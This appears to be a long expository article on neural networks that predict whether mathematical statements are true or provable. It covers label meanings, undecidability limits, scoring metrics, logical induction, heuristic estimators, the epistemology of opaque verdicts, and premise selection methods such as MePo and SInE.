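# Neural networks that predict whether a mathematical statement is true or provable without proving it

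## Predicting truth without a proof, and how such predictions are scored

Mathematicians ordinarily find out whether a statement is true by proving it or finding a counterexample. Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the answer without doing either. Such a network takes a statement as input and outputs a prediction, such as an 80% probability that the statement is true. The prediction can be wrong, but it is still useful to mathematicians and automated provers (programs that search for formal proofs without human help), because both have far more things they could try than time to try them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving*, trace machine learning for theorem proving back to the 1990s and count about two papers on deep learning for it in 2016 and 45 in 2023.

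A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set. The operation doesn't have to satisfy any other rule. *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, What's new, gives a typical problem about magmas: if x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w for all x, y, z and w, must x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z also hold for all x, y and z? The post gives two ways to settle this, which are to derive the second equation from the first by algebra or to find a magma that satisfies the first but not the second.

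Such a magma exists, so the answer is no. One example has five elements, c, p, q, r and s, and every product equals c except p ◇ p = r and r ◇ q = s. Every product is therefore c, r or s, and x ◇ c, x ◇ r and x ◇ s all equal c for any x, so the left side of the first equation is always c. The right side is also always c, because it multiplies by the same w twice, and r ◇ p and s ◇ q both equal c. The second equation fails because p ◇ (p ◇ p) is c, while (p ◇ p) ◇ q is s.

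A truth classifier does none of this. It outputs a true-or-false label or a probability, with no proof. Given the two equations as strings of symbols, it might output a probability of 0.2 that the implication holds. That correctly suggests the implication is false, but it doesn't include a five-element table, so nobody can check it without redoing the work. The competition that Tao's post announced has one stage for each kind of answer. Its page on Reservoir, a package index for Lean (a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof), says that entrants in stage 1 had to answer yes or no. In stage 2, they must submit either a Lean proof or a finite magma in which the implication fails.

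### Four meanings of a label

A classifier learns from labeled statements. A positive label can mean at least four things: that the statement is true, that it is provable, that it is refutable (if the model is meant to predict refutation), or that some prover found a proof within the time limit.

An implication between two laws is true if every magma that obeys the first law also obeys the second. A statement is provable if a derivation from the stated axioms exists, whether or not anyone has found it. For example, *The 62nd William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2001), an undergraduate contest, asked students to show that if (a ◇ b) ◇ a = b for all a and b, then a ◇ (b ◇ a) = b for all a and b. The solution in Equational Theories' *Implications between selected laws* needs two substitutions. Replacing a with b ◇ a in the first law gives ((b ◇ a) ◇ b) ◇ (b ◇ a) = b. Swapping a and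 b in the first law gives (b ◇ a) ◇ b = a, and substituting this into the previous equation gives a ◇ (b ◇ a) = b.

An implication between magma laws is true exactly when it is provable. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) settled all 22,033,636 implications among the 4,694 simplest magma laws. It cites Birkhoff's theorem that an implication holds exactly when finitely many substitutions turn one side of the target equation into the other. This chain of substitutions can be long. One law with only four operations forces a magma to have a single element, and every known proof of this began with a computer search.

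In arithmetic, a statement can be true without being provable. Gödel showed that any consistent list of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a program can write out, leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a refutation. Each of these statements is still true or false of the whole numbers. Bengio and Whitammer (2024) note in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts towards an AI Mathematician* that provable statements make up half of all statements in a complete theory, in the sense that exactly one of each statement and its negation is provable, and much less than half in an incomplete theory.

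A statement is refutable if its negation is provable, which is a stronger condition than having no proof. For example, some groups are commutative and others are not, so the group axioms neither prove nor refute commutativity. Sutcliffe (2008), in *The SZS Ontologies for Automated Reasoning Software*, defined standard labels that distinguish these cases. "Theorem" means that the conjecture is true in every situation where the axioms are true, "CounterSatisfiable" that it is false in at least one such situation, and "CounterTheorem" that it is false in all of them. Every problem is either Theorem or CounterSatisfiable, but not both. Commutativity of groups is CounterSatisfiable but not a CounterTheorem, so if a dataset labels it "false", the label can only mean that it does not follow from the axioms.

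The remaining kind of label depends on the prover as much as on the statement. In *Machine learning for first-order theorem proving*, Bridge, Holden and Paulson ran the prover E on 6,118 problems with each of five search settings, for up to 100 seconds of processor time per run. No setting found a proof for 41.7% of the problems. Of the 1,530 test problems, the best single setting proved 774 and the five together proved 906. So 132 problems would be labelled failures in a dataset made with the best setting alone but successes in one made with all five. TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, the current list of standard labels, accordingly separates "Timeout" and "GaveUp" from all labels about logic.

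### Three tasks and the origin of their labels

Premise selection means choosing, from a large library, the known facts likely to help prove a given statement. For example, if the goal is to prove x + y = y + x for whole numbers, and the library contains the principle of induction, the fact that x + 0 = x, and the fact that there are infinitely many primes, a good selector ranks the first two above the third. *Internal Guidance for Satallax* (2016) uses this goal to explain how a prover can learn from its earlier searches. The paper counts a fact as a positive example if that fact contributed to the final proof. The label therefore depends on which proof the search found, and a fact that would have led to another, perhaps shorter, proof but was not used in this one is labeled negative.

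The five-element example is a truth classification task, which Bengio and Whitammer describe as guessing "the truth of a statement without seeing its proof or disproof". When the label is whether a prover succeeded, the output is a provability estimate, a score for how likely that prover is to succeed.

In conjecture generation, the model outputs the statement. Given 1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, it might propose that the first n odd numbers add up to n², which is true. Given 41, 43, 47 and 53, the first values of n² + n + 41, it might propose that every value is prime. That holds from n = 0 to n = 39 but fails at n = 40, where the value is 41². A generator therefore needs a way to discard false proposals and a way to measure which true ones are worth having. Bengio and Whitammer would value a theorem by how many other statements become provable within a few steps once the theorem is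 in the library.

The labels come from proofs, counterexamples and timeouts. A few proofs can label many statements. Bolan and colleagues needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of their 8,178,279 true implications and inferred the others, mostly by chaining. To show that an implication was false, they looked for a magma that violates it. Provers for Lean can similarly try to prove a statement's negation, and *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes trying this on statements that the prover had failed to prove.

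A computer-checked label is reliable for the formal statement, but that statement may differ from what its author meant. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran their Lean prover on open conjectures and obtained short disproofs of several because the formal versions were wrong. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) flags 18 of 227 statements from four university textbooks as false as written or stripped of needed context, so a dataset that labels every textbook statement "true" would contain errors.

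### Why every classifier errs infinitely often

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide for every formula of first-order logic whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. First-order logic is the language of "for all", "there exists", "and", "or" and "not", and most of mathematics can be expressed in it, given axioms. The theorem limits truth classifiers because they are programs, so none can correctly judge the validity of every formula.

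Any classifier that always halts with a yes or a no on whether a first-order formula is valid must be wrong about infinitely many formulas. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a second program could store the correct answers for those formulas in a table and run the classifier on all the others. This program would always halt and always be right, so it would decide first-order validity, which Church showed to be impossible. The argument works even if nobody knows what the table contains, because Church's theorem rules out the existence of such a program, not just its discovery. The result applies to a neural network with fixed weights and a cut-off at 0.5, regardless of how much data it was trained on or how many layers it has. Nor can the network's errors all fall within a family of formulas that another program can recognise and answer correctly, because that program could replace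 the table in the same argument.

Undecidability does not determine how often a classifier errs on the formulas people meet. A classifier could err on infinitely many formulas and still be right about every formula with fewer than, say, a thousand symbols, because there are only finitely many of those. For example, Bolan and colleagues point out that implication between equational laws of magmas is undecidable in general, yet their project produced a complete table of answers for the 4,694 laws it covered. A network's accuracy on a given collection of formulas therefore has to be measured.

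### Scoring five predictions

To compare the usual measures, suppose a classifier has assigned probabilities to five implications, three of which are true. *33rd Putnam 1972* contains the counterexample for the third row, a commutative but non-associative operation on a set of three elements, and Equational Theories contains the proof for the fourth.

| Implication | Correct answer | Probability of "true" | Log loss | Squared error |
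|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x | true | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| (a ◇ b) ◇ a = b implies a ◇ (b ◇ a) = b | true | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| x ◇ y = y ◇ x implies x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z | false | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| x ◇ y = (y ◇ y) ◇ x implies x ◇ y = y ◇ x | true | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w implies x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z | false | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct when every probability above 0.5 counts as "true". The classifier gets three of five right, or 60%. The base rate, the share of statements that are true, is also 60%, so a program that always answers "true" does equally well without reading the statements. Giving the same answer every time can score even higher on real datasets. Of the implications that Bolan and colleagues settled, 37.12% are true, so always answering "false" scores 62.88%. One of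 the five search settings that Bridge and colleagues tested was the fastest on 7.9% of problems, so a program that always predicted that it would not be the fastest would be right 92.1% of the time.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, so it does not depend on a cut-off. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Three true and two false statements make six pairs. The classifier orders five correctly, but it scores "commutative implies associative" (0.6) above the true statement at 0.4. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, which means its scores carry information that accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 did not show.

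Premise selection should be scored by recall among the top k, the share of the useful facts that appear in the first k places of the ranking. Suppose the same five scores ranked five candidate facts, and the proof used the three marked "true". Recall is then 2/3 for the top two or three, and 1 for the top four. A useless fact on the list only lengthens the prover's search, but leaving out a useful one may make the proof impossible.

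Two further measures, log loss and the Brier score, use the probabilities directly. Log loss is −ln p for a true statement and −ln(1 − p) for a false one, averaged over the set, where p is the predicted probability of "true". The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better for both. The classifier has a log loss of 0.477 and a Brier score of 0.162, against 0.673 and 0.240 for a constant guess of 0.6. Under either measure, a forecaster who believes a statement has a 0.7 probability of being true gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, because a single error can add any amount to its sum but at most 1 to the sum behind the Brier score. Had the classifier given the true statement in the fourth row 0.001 instead of 0.4, its log loss would have more than tripled, to 1.675,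 while its Brier score would have risen to 0.290.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the statements given a probability of 0.8 should be true. The five probabilities add up to 2.9, close to the three statements that are true, but five cases are far too few for a real test. Good calibration doesn't show that a predictor can tell true statements from false ones. A constant guess of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on this set but has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every probability would make calibration worse, lowering the expected number of true statements to 1.45, but would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. All of these measures only compare probabilities with answers, so they don't depend on what it means to give a probability to a statement whose truth is already fixed.

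### What the held-out split decides

A network can memorize its training examples, so researchers score it on examples reserved for testing. The rule for choosing which examples to reserve is called the held-out split. Bridge and colleagues trained on half of their problems, used a quarter to adjust the learning method's settings, and computed their results on the last quarter.

The most common rule is to split the data at random, but with mathematical data this can leak test answers into the training set. If the training set contains "A implies B" and "B implies C", then "A implies C" follows, and that may well be a test question. Every implication between magma laws also has a mirror image with the same answer, made by reversing the order of each product, and a random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Bolan and colleagues also found that 1,496 of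 the 4,694 laws force a magma to have a single element. Each of these implies every other law, so together they account for about 86% of all true implications. A network trained on a few pairs containing such a law can answer the remaining pairs that start with it without using the second equation.

A high score on a random split is evidence that the network can fill gaps in a collection it has largely seen. Keeping whole laws out of training is a harder test. A deliberate distribution shift, where the test statements differ in kind or size from the training statements, is harder still. For example, a network could be trained on laws with at most four operations and tested on some of the 57,882 laws with five. Bolan and colleagues suggest that one of their networks might work on larger laws, but they report no such test.

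Evaluators of language models seldom control the training data, which may include published solutions, so they split problems by date instead. Moalla and colleagues treat the 2025 Putnam competition and the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad as unseen for models released before them. Conjectures that are still open when a model makes its prediction guard more strongly against leaked solutions, because no solution exists yet, but the prediction can't be scored until somebody settles the conjecture.

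## What a probability for an unproved statement could mean

If a coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads, about half of a long series of tosses will be heads. Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is either true or false, so there is no series of trials in which it is true some of the time. Mathematicians still find such statements more or less likely, and they change their minds as evidence comes in. Several theories try to explain when a degree of belief in an unproved statement is reasonable.

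### Plausible reasoning and intuition

George Pólya was among the first to study how mathematicians reason about unproved statements (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., *Logical Induction*, 2016). His *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) relies on a simple pattern. If A implies B, then refuting B refutes A, while verifying B makes A more credible without proving it. A gains more credibility if B would have been unlikely were A false.

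One of Pólya's examples is Euler's formula 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6. Euler found it by treating an infinite series as if it were a polynomial, a step nobody had justified. To six decimals, π²/6 is 1.644934, which matched the value Euler had already calculated for the sum. A wrong formula would be unlikely to match so closely, so the agreement was strong evidence. Pólya's patterns show whether evidence should raise or lower belief in a statement, but not by how much.

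Alan Turing wrote in 1939 that mathematical reasoning combines two faculties, "intuition and ingenuity" (quoted in Runge 2026, *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*). Intuition makes spontaneous judgments without conscious reasoning, and they are often but not always correct. Ingenuity arranges propositions, and perhaps diagrams, so that nobody would seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. A truth classifier resembles intuition because it gives a verdict without steps. Turing did not say how much confidence such a verdict deserves.

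### Why probability theory gives every theorem probability 1

Probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about logic, though it seems the natural way to put numbers on Pólya's patterns. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a long enough calculation proves it, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The claim must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives the claim probability 0. A probability of 10% therefore breaks the law, even though it is a sensible estimate for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

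The usual defense of probability theory is that a person whose beliefs break its laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always win against somebody who hasn't, so people would again have to know every logical fact to avoid a certain loss, which is an unreasonable requirement.

In 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a solution for reasoners with limited resources. The laws of probability apply only within a limited collection of sentences, and only to the logical relations that the reasoner can establish there. For example, suppose the collection contains "the digit is 7" and "the digit is odd", both about some digit of π, but none of the steps for calculating it. The reasoner can see that the first sentence implies the second, so it may assign them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, but not 0.6 and 0.5. Neither probability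 has to be 0 or 1 until the reasoner adds the calculation to the collection.

Coherence within the collection doesn't determine the probabilities, since 0.9 and 0.95 would satisfy it as well as 0.1 and 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this difficulty about related proposals, which enforce the law only after somebody has proved the implication and leave open what the probability should be before that.

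### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market that runs forever. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. Each day the market sets its prices, and a slow program adds newly proved theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

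The traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. Each must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day n is at most a polynomial in n, such as n³. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. Without this condition, there might be no price at which traders would stop trading a statement such as "this statement's price is below 50 cents". They should buy at any price below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and sell at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. If a continuous strategy buys at one price and sells at another, it must do neither at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

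A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, the proof appears on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader spends only $4.50 before the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also exploit the prices of statements that are never proved. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable, a trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays $5 for shares worth at least $10.

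The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet it. The algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders, limits each one's losses and merges them into a single trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true, so the merged trader's total gain stays below $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, so none can.

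Many properties follow from this one criterion. Every price converges to a limit, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. The limit is $1 for every theorem and $0 for every refutable statement. Prices can also become accurate long before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program proves that its output is 0, 1 or 2. For large enough n, the market gives the nth of these statements a price near $1 by day n, even if running the program takes far longer than n days.

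No such pattern is available for far digits of π. Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 15 cents as n grew. A trader could sell one share for each digit, collecting 15 cents every time and paying out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. It would have to limit its open bets while waiting for the digits, but its total profit could grow without limit. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. The price therefore approaches 10 cents for large n, provided that the digits look random to every trader with the market's computing time. A probability of 0.1 then means that no efficient betting strategy can beat that price in the long run.

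Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute force, and for each candidate list of prices it considers every combination of truth values for the statements traded. For 100 statements, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The thousandth trader on the list starts with a weight below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a pattern that only this trader can detect hardly affects prices until the trader has multiplied its money enormously. The algorithm also can't direct its effort toward a particular question. Its guarantees concern what happens eventually, so they don't apply to its price for Goldbach's conjecture on any given day. They also don't cover a neural network with fixed weights.

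The theory also limits how far examples can support a general claim. In 1964, Gaifman suggested that belief in a claim about all numbers should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its cases hold. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this for every such claim and also become logically consistent in the limit. Their market does not meet Gaifman's condition. In the example of the slow program, it becomes confident about each new output but need not become certain that the pattern holds for all inputs.

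### The presumption of independence

A mathematician who is asked about Goldbach's conjecture looks for a reason it should be true. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study one common kind of reason. When nothing is known about how two events are related, the mathematician treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities, then revises the estimate if a connection turns up.

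For example, we can estimate the number of ways to write N = 1,000,000 as a sum of two primes. Ignoring order, there are about 500,000 ways to split N into x and N − x. The chance that a random number near N is prime is about 1/ln N, or 1/13.8. If "x is prime" and "N − x is prime" were independent, both numbers would be prime in about 500,000/(ln N)² = 2,620 of the splits. But the two events are related through divisibility, and each such relation gives a correction to the estimate.

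| Estimate for N = 1,000,000 | Prime pairs |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 2,620 |
| Corrected for divisibility by 2 | 5,239 |
| Corrected for 2 and 3 | 3,929 |
| Corrected for 2, 3 and 5 | 4,912 |
| Corrected for all primes | 4,612 |
| Also allowing for more primes among smaller numbers | 5,417 |
| True count | 5,402 |

Since N is even, N − x is odd whenever x is odd. Both are therefore odd half the time, instead of the quarter that independence implies, which doubles the estimate. N leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so x and N − x both avoid being multiples of 3 only when x leaves a remainder of 2. That happens a third of the time instead of the expected 4/9, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. Because 5 divides N, x is a multiple of 5 exactly when N − x is, which raises the estimate by a quarter. The remaining primes together lower it by about 6%. The last correction replaces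 1/ln N with the actual densities of primes near x and N − x, since smaller numbers are more often prime. The result, which follows a formula that Hardy and Littlewood published in 1923, is within 0.3% of the true count.

If the number of pairs followed a Poisson distribution with mean 5,417, the probability of finding none would be e⁻⁵⁴¹⁷. It would generally be even smaller for larger even numbers, which is why the heuristic favors Goldbach's conjecture so strongly. But Christiano and colleagues warn that this probability accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that somebody has overlooked a connection. For N = 1,000,001, assuming independence alone again gives an estimate of about 2,620 pairs, but there are none. One of two primes with an odd sum must be 2, and 1,000,001 − 2 = 999,999 is divisible by 3.

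Sometimes the connection is much harder to see. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a heuristic argument by Erdős and Ulam for Fermat's last theorem, which says that aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ has no solution in positive whole numbers when k is greater than 2. In a simple version, there are roughly M² pairs of numbers of about size M, and a number near Mᵏ is a kth power with probability about 1/(kMᵏ⁻¹), so the expected number of solutions is roughly M³⁻ᵏ/k. For k = 4 this shrinks quickly as M grows, which suggests few solutions or none. For k = 3 it stays at about 1/3 each time M doubles, which predicts infinitely many solutions. Euler's work on cubes showed in the 18th century that there are none, and no divisibility check as simple as the one for 1,000,001 explains why.

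Despite such failures, Christiano and colleagues think the method covers most open questions in number theory. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they judged which arguments were convincing and couldn't measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

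To remove that dependence on judgment, they ask for a heuristic estimator, a program that reads a statement and a set of arguments and outputs a probability. Unlike a proof checker, it gives a best estimate even without a proof. Its estimates should add up correctly, agree with whatever has been proved, and stay the same when irrelevant or repeated arguments are added. These conditions rule out some simple estimators, such as one that always picks the midpoint of the proved bounds. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing else is known, it estimates 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Those estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

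Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all their conditions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds another condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. None of these conditions requires every good argument to improve the estimate. That requirement would be too strict, because the correction for 3 in the table is valid but moves the estimate from 163 below the true count to 1,473 below it.

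### Learning to guess what is provable

Both of these theories start from rules for rational belief. Bengio and Malkin's essay (the available version credits Bengio and Whitammer) instead treats guessing whether a statement is provable as a problem of learning from examples, like language modeling. A language model trains on a tiny share of all sensible paragraphs and learns to estimate whether a new string of characters could be one. A mathematical learner would train on some provable statements and learn to estimate whether a new statement is provable too. The essay proposes testing this on held-out theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library, by asking for a prediction before any attempt at a proof.

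On this view, a probability is a forecast for a statement drawn from some distribution, so it depends on that distribution. Mathlib contains theorems and no refuted conjectures, so 100% of its statements are provable. A test also needs unprovable statements, and the choice of these determines how hard it is. If they are random strings of symbols, the model can succeed by recognizing what mathematicians tend to write. It would need to do more than that to tell theorems from near misses, such as a theorem with one assumption removed.

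Bengio and Whitammer would also use the probabilities to decide which statements to investigate. They measure the expected information from settling a statement with probability p by its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.14 bits at p = 0.98. A system that followed this measure alone would give low priority to a conjecture that everybody already believes, even if the proof itself would be valuable.

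Runge defines a statement's provability as the chance that a given machine proves it within a fixed amount of computation. If the machine's search involves random choices, this chance is an ordinary frequency, unlike a probability of truth, because somebody could run the search 100 times and count the successes.

### Can an opaque verdict be mathematical knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about whether believing a network's verdict would count as mathematical knowledge, even if all its earlier verdicts had been right. The dispute began with the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring regions must differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to a check of 1,834 graphs, which took a computer more than a month. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians now knew the theorem only empirically, because their belief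 depended on the reliability of a machine. Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that the program carried out human reasoning. He thought people could rely on it unless they had a reason to doubt it, just as a mathematician who remembers proving a lemma can use it without first running experiments on human memory.

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) accept Burge's argument but deny that it extends to neural networks. They imagine a network that learns from examples to tell whether a graph can be colored with four colors, makes no mistakes in testing, and then classifies all 1,834 graphs as four-colorable. Appel and Haken could explain what their program was doing at each point and why, but nobody can explain how the network arrives at its classifications. Duede and Davey therefore conclude that the network has not done anyone's reasoning for them. Its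 record gives strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem, but not knowledge based on reason alone.

Their remedy is a proof checker. If an opaque network also writes a formal proof, a program whose steps people understand can check it, and the result is knowledge based on reason even if the proof is too long for any human to read. A truth classifier produces no proof to check, so on their account its verdict can provide at most inductive support.

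One reply is that inductive support can be enough for knowledge. Many philosophers hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a sufficiently reliable process, even if nobody understands it. Tymoczko accepted that people knew the four-color theorem, but classed that knowledge as empirical. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker went further in 1980, arguing that mathematics had always been partly empirical. On either view, an opaque network can still provide knowledge, though of a different kind.

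That reply depends on how reliable testing can show the network to be. Suppose the network answered correctly on all 10,000 test graphs. With 95% confidence, its error rate on similar graphs is below about 0.03%. But Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem needs correct answers on all 1,834 of its graphs. At an error rate of 0.03%, with independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake is 42%. Getting that chance below 1% with the same confidence would take about 550,000 tests without an error. The calculation also assumes that the 1,834 graphs resemble the test graphs, which may not hold because Appel and Haken chose theirs to meet the needs of the proof.

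Probabilistic primality tests also give verdicts without proof, but they come with a guarantee. The Miller–Rabin test uses a random number to look for evidence that n is composite. If n is odd and composite, at least three quarters of the possible choices reveal it, so n passes ten independent rounds with a probability of at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. This bound is proved for every odd composite n, so it doesn't depend on whether n resembles earlier test cases. More rounds lower the bound further, whereas running a network with fixed weights again on the same statement normally gives the same answer, even if it is wrong.

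The probability that n is prime depends both on this guarantee and on how likely n was to be prime before the test. Among random odd numbers with 1,000 digits, about 1,150 are composite for each prime. If such a number passes ten rounds, the guarantee limits the probability that it is composite to about 0.1%, not one in a million.

Philosophers disagree about these tests too. Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject the evidence they provide, since it can be more reliable than a long proof that a human has checked. Kenny Easwaran answered in 2009 that readers can convince themselves of a proof from the text alone, while with a probabilistic test they must trust that the author chose the numbers at random. Readers of a network's test results must similarly trust that nobody selected the test cases to make the network look more accurate.

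Doron Zeilberger suggested in 1993 that mathematicians might start publishing probabilities for unproved statements. He imagined a future paper announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999 and that establishing this with certainty would cost $10 billion. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved statements and concludes that such "semi-rigorous proofs" would unavoidably involve some subjectivity.

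## Ranking useful facts for a proof, from symbol counts to deep networks, 2003 to 2019

Premise selectors, which rank the facts in a library by their likely usefulness in a proof, were the first predictors regularly used in theorem proving. Researchers ranked the facts using symbol counts, then records of earlier proofs and, from 2016, deep networks. Language models now do much of this ranking.

### Why provers fail on a whole library

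Automated provers such as E and Vampire negate the goal, convert it and the available facts into clauses (basic claims joined by "or"), and derive new clauses until they reach a contradiction. E divides its clauses into a processed and an unprocessed set. At each step it picks an unprocessed clause, combines it with the processed ones, and adds the resulting clauses to the unprocessed set. Ten clauses form 45 pairs to try, while 10,000 form about 50 million, and every successful combination adds another clause.

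*Lightweight Relevance Filtering for Machine-Generated Resolution Problems* (Meng and Paulson, 2007) describes the results of connecting provers to the proof assistant Isabelle. A typical problem contained between 1,300 and 2,500 clauses, and with 50 seconds per problem, the provers seldom solved more than 60%. For 52 of the 285 test problems, a contradiction needed only two or three clauses, so their size was the only difficulty. Adding fifty clauses to a problem hurt the provers' performance, which Meng and Paulson had not expected because a prover derives hundreds of thousands of clauses anyway.

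A relevance filter discards most of the library before the search starts. It may discard a fact that the proof needs, so a stricter filter isn't always better. With Meng and Paulson's filter, Vampire's success rate peaked at a setting that cut the average problem from 909 clauses to 142, and fell when the filter was stricter. About 8% of the filtered problems had lost a clause that a known proof used, yet the provers solved more problems overall with the filter.

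### Filters that count symbols

Meng and Paulson's filter, later known as MePo, begins by marking the goal's symbols as relevant. A clause with n symbols, of which m are relevant, scores m/n. The filter selects clauses that score at least 0.6, marks all their symbols as relevant, and scores the remaining clauses again. After each round the threshold p rises to p + (1 − p)/2.4, from 0.6 to 0.77 and then to 0.86. This stops the selection from spreading through the whole library.

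Suppose the goal is A ∩ B ⊆ A, and the library contains three facts about sets. The subset rule is that A ⊆ B if every member of A is a member of B. The intersection rule is that x ∈ A ∩ B exactly when x ∈ A and x ∈ B. Commutativity means that A ∩ B = B ∩ A. The obvious proof uses the two rules but not commutativity.

The goal's symbols are ∩ and ⊆. As written, the subset rule contains ⊆ and ∈, and the intersection rule contains ∩ and ∈, so each scores 1/2. Commutativity contains only ∩ (equality doesn't count here) and scores 1. The filter would keep the useless fact and discard both useful ones. In practice, Meng and Paulson found that their filter often rejected the subset rule, and it became the only theorem they forced into every problem.

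To handle cases like this, they gave rare symbols more weight. A relevant symbol that occurs k times in the library counts as 1 + 2/log(k + 1) instead of 1. If ∩ occurs 40 times and ⊆ 200 times, their weights are 1.54 and 1.38 (with natural logarithms). In the first round, the intersection rule then scores 1.54/2.54 = 0.61 and passes, while the subset rule scores 1.38/2.38 = 0.58 and fails. Accepting the intersection rule makes ∈ relevant, so the subset rule scores 1 and passes in the second round.

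Hoder and Voronkov's *Sine Qua Non for Large Theory Reasoning* gives the full description of SInE, which uses rarity differently. SInE adds a fact for a relevant symbol only if no other symbol in that fact occurs in fewer facts. The idea is that a specific term is usually rarer than the general terms that define it. If ∈ is the most common of the three symbols in the example, SInE adds the subset rule for ⊆ and the other two facts for ∩.

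The rule is fast, but an irrelevant fact in the library can make it miss one that the proof needs. In one of Hoder and Voronkov's examples, the goal is to show that beer is a liquid, given that beer is a beverage and beverages are liquids. The library also says that Guinness and Pilsner are beers. "Beer" therefore occurs in three facts and "beverage" in two, so "beer" can't bring in the fact that beer is a beverage, and the proof is impossible. Deleting the fact about Pilsner makes the counts equal, and SInE then finds every fact it needs. To make the rule less sensitive to such small differences, Hoder and Voronkov added a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.5, a symbol can bring in a fact if it is at most 1.5 times as common as the rarest symbol in that fact.

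SInE won the large-library division of the provers' annual competition in 2008, solving 88 of 150 problems, 12 more than the runner-up. Hoder and Voronkov also found that Vampire could solve 373 large problems, those with at least 80,000 basic formulas. It solved 187 of them only with SInE and three only without it. A filter that doesn't use the meanings of symbols can therefore be very useful, which makes it a demanding baseline for networks.

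### Learning from earlier proofs

Symbol counts don't reflect which facts have been useful before. Meng and Paulson tested a crude way to use that history. They kept only clauses that had appeared in some successful proof, and the success rate rose from about 60% to 80%. They left the method out of their tool because its behavior would have depended on the user's past proof attempts and been hard to predict.

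In the early 2000s, Josef Urban began training learners on the library of the proof assistant Mizar. His later system, MaLARea, alternates between proving and learning. Provers attempt a set of problems, a learner trains on the proofs they find, and the provers retry the unsolved problems using facts the learner selects. The learner then trains on any new proofs as well, and the cycle repeats.

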